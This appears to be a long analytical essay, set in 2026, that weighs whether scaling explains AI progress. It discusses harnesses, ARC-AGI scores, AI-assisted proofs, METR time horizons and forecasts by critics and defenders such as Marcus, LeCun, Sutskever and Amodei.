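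Modern AI products do contain a lot of conventional software. A harness is the program that runs a model's tools, stores its notes and decides what information it receives. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The harness had more than 500,000 lines of code, and researchers estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. But Infobae rejects the charge that AI companies conceal this software, because they write openly about harnesses and call the work software engineering.

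A harness can make a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% with a minimal harness and 99.1% with one adapted to its memory functions. But better models raised the best score with the minimal harness from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says his team deletes unnecessary instructions and code with each new model.

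The dispute is partly about what "scaling" means. A narrow definition is putting more parameters, data and computation into an unchanged method. This excludes much of the progress of 2026, which seems to have come mostly from better methods. Amodei's broader definition includes reinforcement learning and any other objective that developers can keep scaling. Almost every success then counts as scaling, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

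Asking whether a component gets better with more computation is one way to make the question factual. A rule in payment software that blocks refunds above $500 works from the first day, and more computation doesn't improve it. Reinforcement learning does improve with computation, up to a point. Proof checkers don't fit neatly into either side's account. A checker is a fixed set of rules, the kind of program Marcus favours, but it lets a model benefit from far more attempts by rejecting wrong answers.

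### Did symbolic tools produce the mathematics?

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called this amazing but denied that it showed general intelligence. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and he and Claude had relied on Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics written for it. Marcus doubted that such tools would help much in biology or business. He compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, an impressive use of brute force that did not carry over to much else.

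Other accounts give the model more credit. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that Alpöge wrote that he chose the approach and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Marcus also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000.

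Earlier results depended even less on Lean. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's Astra solved ten major open problems using about $2,000 worth of tokens, and translated its arguments into Lean only afterwards. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two public models then proved one of the ten results in an ordinary chat window. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a single model. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with the same prompt, and used an average of three hours of computation per solution (Zvi, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*).

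The comparison with Deep Blue is therefore weak. Deep Blue could only play chess, while these models are general-purpose. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, says in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* that the company's training methods are not specific to mathematics and should work in other sciences.

Marcus has a better argument in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026). He writes that the system behind the October results could be a real step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data, and that OpenAI disclosed too little for anyone to tell. A model that solves a problem without Lean may still have learned from a vast number of proofs that Lean checked during training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that many mathematicians share his frustration with the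 secrecy. One team found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow, does not match the argument in the accompanying paper.

The gains extend beyond mathematics and code to robotics. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It also beat most systems built specifically for robots. But as with mathematics and code, a computer can check whether a simulated robot has succeeded, so work that can't be checked automatically would be a harder test.

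A run of discoveries can also make models seem to be improving faster than they are. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* points out that a mathematician then got the same result from the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Part of the apparent leap may have come from trying models on more problems.

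### Is 50% success good enough?

By May 2026, METR's time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate had reached about 16 hours. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that we can learn almost nothing about reliability from a 50% success rate, and he considers reliability the main problem with AI systems.

The gap could be large under a simple model Toby Ord proposed in 2025, in which an AI agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. An agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would complete five-hour tasks about 80% of the time, but would reach 99% only on tasks of 14 minutes or less. To complete 16-hour tasks 99% of the time, its 50% horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) would have to be 69 times longer. That is about six doublings, which would take about three years at one doubling every six months.

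If Ord's assumption holds, poor reliability will delay progress without putting a ceiling on it. Marcus suspects that current approaches may be unable to fix some failures, such as hallucinations and faulty reasoning about the world. He makes a weaker claim in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), where he allows that models may be getting more reliable but argues that they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars invested. That claim could be right even if deep learning has no ceiling.

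### Do models generalise worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever did as much as anyone to start the scaling era at OpenAI, and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025, and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with much bigger computers. He believes that models generalise dramatically worse than people. A model may excel at programming contests, yet introduce a second bug when a user asks it to fix the first, and then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared such a model to a student who practises for contests for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who also does well after only 100 hours is likely to have the better career.

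Sutskever later clarified that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that something important would still be missing. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder Ilya* reports that he also expects AI to one day do everything people can do. He thinks a better way of learning exists and that researchers should look for it. Nvidia invested $5 billion in his company in July 2026, but he has kept its work almost entirely secret, according to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*.

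Defenders of scaling can reply that broad enough training makes poor generalisation matter less, because fewer tasks are new to the model. This reply is weaker for jobs that depend on a firm's unwritten habits, which no developer can include in the training data.

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system copes with new tasks. His foundation, ARC Prize, defines general intelligence in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the first test, ARC-AGI-1, the system has to infer a rule for changing a coloured grid from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, which took far more computation to train, scored only about 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3 reached 76% at the end of that year by reasoning at length. These results were good evidence for Chollet's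 view that larger pretraining runs alone would not be enough.

That year Chollet also said that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revisits the remark. At the end of 2025 ARC Prize's website still carried the line "New ideas still needed". In May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

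By September, Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet said in August that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them and they were not developed for the test.

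By this measure, a language model now learns new games more efficiently than most people. But the measure counts only the moves made during the test. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence also counts a learner's earlier experience, so Astra would score much lower under it because of its training data.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about sceptics who name a feat that would change their minds, see AI achieve it, and then name another. ARC Prize does keep making harder tests, but Chollet said in 2024 that he would accept that general intelligence had arrived once researchers could no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

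### Can a model learn about the world from text?

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who now heads AMI Labs, said in Paris on 16 September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy reports in *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). He thinks an intelligent system needs a model of how the world behaves, which it can learn only partly from text.

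His best-known argument compares a language model with a child. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives his figures. A model's training text might contain 20 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at 2 megabytes per second the eyes would have sent the brain about 115 terabytes. By age four, then, a child has received more data than a leading model, and nearly all of it is about the physical world.

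Raw bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can use, though. Finzi and colleagues found that most of the detail in images is unpredictable. Children who are blind from birth also learn how objects behave. LeCun's proposed architecture, JEPA, is meant to deal with unpredictable detail. It converts the visible and hidden parts of a video into lists of numbers and learns to predict the second list from the first. It doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details like the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

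Language models also seem to build models of unfamiliar worlds. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned new games into compact sets of logical rules, and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. Nobody had programmed those rules, so the finding counts against Marcus's view that symbolic reasoning has to come from outside the network. But the games are far simpler than real environments such as a kitchen or a busy street.

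LeCun has also argued that mistakes must accumulate when a model writes one token at a time, so a long answer will almost certainly go wrong. His argument assumes that the model can never recover from a mistake. Long mathematical proofs written by models are strong evidence against that assumption, because one uncorrected error invalidates a proof. Bubeck says that any system able to produce such proofs must be able to find and fix its own errors.

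Sutton objects that language models learn what people would say rather than what would happen. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that predicting text gives a model no goal in the world, so it can't find out whether its actions were good. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake models built on human knowledge, which would be another case of his bitter lesson.

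Reinforcement learning partly answers his objection. A model that tries to prove a theorem has a goal and finds out whether it succeeded. It can also discover things no person knew, as the results of 2026 show. But developers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it, so a model that has worked with someone for months can draw on that experience only through its notes.

Continual learning may also be hard for standard networks. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image tasks, one after another. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model's. More data made the problem worse. The researchers prevented the decline by regularly resetting a few little-used units to random values, so the flaw was in the standard training method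 and a small change could fix it.

### Is computation losing its link with performance?

Sara Hooker, who formerly led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training computation and performance is uncertain and changing rapidly. Small models often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, which had about 22 times as many parameters.

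Llama, though smaller, trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so Falcon's training took only about five times as much computation. Llama still performed better, which supports Hooker's point that better data and methods can matter more than size.

Results on the ARC tests also support her. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best ARC-AGI-2 score in the annual contest, where programs have to run offline on limited hardware, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in December 2026. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a system with no neural network, which searches for short programs to explain the examples. It scored 13% on the test's public tasks at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Combined with the winning network of 2025, it scored 31.5%, compared with 24% for the network alone, which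 fits Marcus's case for hybrids. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles. The whole experiment took just over four hours on one H100.

But small models do much worse on the newest test. The table combines Cognizant's results on public tasks with scores that ARC Prize published for general-purpose models.

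| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Cognizant's specialised model | 76% | 17% | – |

Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's current models, scores close to Fable on the oldest test and near zero on the newest. Companies rarely publish the size of their models, and the harnesses may differ, so the table cannot isolate the effect of scale. But it suggests that small models catch up on old problems while the largest models still have a big advantage on new ones.

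### What do the defenders of scaling argue?

Defenders at the leading laboratories point out that the same general approach has kept working in one field after another. Amodei still holds his 2017 hypothesis, which implies that clever new methods matter little. Alex Albert, also of Anthropic, predicts that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too" (quoted in Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Fable 5.2 can do some robot tasks that Anthropic never explicitly trained it on, as one would expect if a general learner were acquiring general skills.

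Some outsiders have come to a similar view. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027 (Patel, 2026). His main reason is that AI may soon do AI research as well as the best human researchers. That would speed up the discovery of new methods, so his forecast could come true even if scaling up today's methods is not enough.

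The best reply is that success in fields with checkable answers may not carry over to others. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Marcus adds that a baby that doubles its weight in four months does not keep growing at that rate. Neither argument gives a reason to expect progress to stop at a particular point.

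### Which critics dispute Furman's conclusion?

To refute Furman, a critic would need a reason to think that networks would remain worse than some other learner at any scale. Marcus once had an example. Around the turn of the century, he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. Given an odd number such as 1111, a network would output 1110. A person would assume that the rule was to copy every digit. The network learned each digit separately, and its training data never had a 1 in the last place, so training on more even numbers could not correct the error.

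This was a real ceiling, caused by a lack of the simplicity bias that Furman's argument depends on. But networks that reuse the same weights at every position can avoid this failure, so the example does not apply to deep learning as a whole. Marcus still comes closest to disputing Furman, since he doubts that any network could be reliable without symbolic parts and has said that the field needs to start from scratch.

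LeCun expects a ceiling for language models but not for deep learning, since his proposed alternative, JEPA, is also a neural network that learns by gradient descent. Sutton likewise objects to imitation and to standard ways of training, but he believes strongly in methods that improve with computation. Sutskever, Chollet and Hooker mainly dispute the practical importance of Furman's conclusion. If a better method needed only a thousandth of the data or computation, it would hardly matter that the current one has no ceiling.

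### Whose predictions came true?

Critics have repeatedly underestimated what AI could do. In January 2022 LeCun said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year ChatGPT could explain this. Bubeck recalls that at a conference about eighteen months before his interview, 80% of the mathematicians in the room thought scaled-up language models could not solve open research problems.

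In spring 2025 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis ridiculed a forecast that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy intellectual tasks longer than an hour. They also argued, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, that METR's graph was useless for predicting future abilities. The graph then showed a time horizon of about 1.7 hours for o3. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, as METR had estimated, it would have grown to about six hours by May 2026. It reached 16 hours, so the estimated trend was too low. The forecast about messy work is harder to assess because METR's tasks are mostly tidy.

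In May 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport predicted in Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* that AI mathematics would rely on smaller, cheaper models with more powerful scaffolding. Five months later, OpenAI's many new results came from a single frontier model with a standard prompt. But Marcus correctly predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help more in mathematics than in other fields. He had also warned in 2023 that it would be hard to profit from generative AI. Three years later Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast, but the company was again making an operating loss.

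Some optimists were also wrong, because they expected progress too soon. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Neither prediction came true on time, although AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

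The writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected more progress than most people, but predicted models would reach only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

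Todd's results are a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will soon stop improving. But they do not separate the effect of scale from that of better methods, since a forecaster could predict the abilities correctly while being wrong about their cause. Progress was also unusually fast during those 18 months, so a forecaster who expected an ordinary pace would have looked too cautious.
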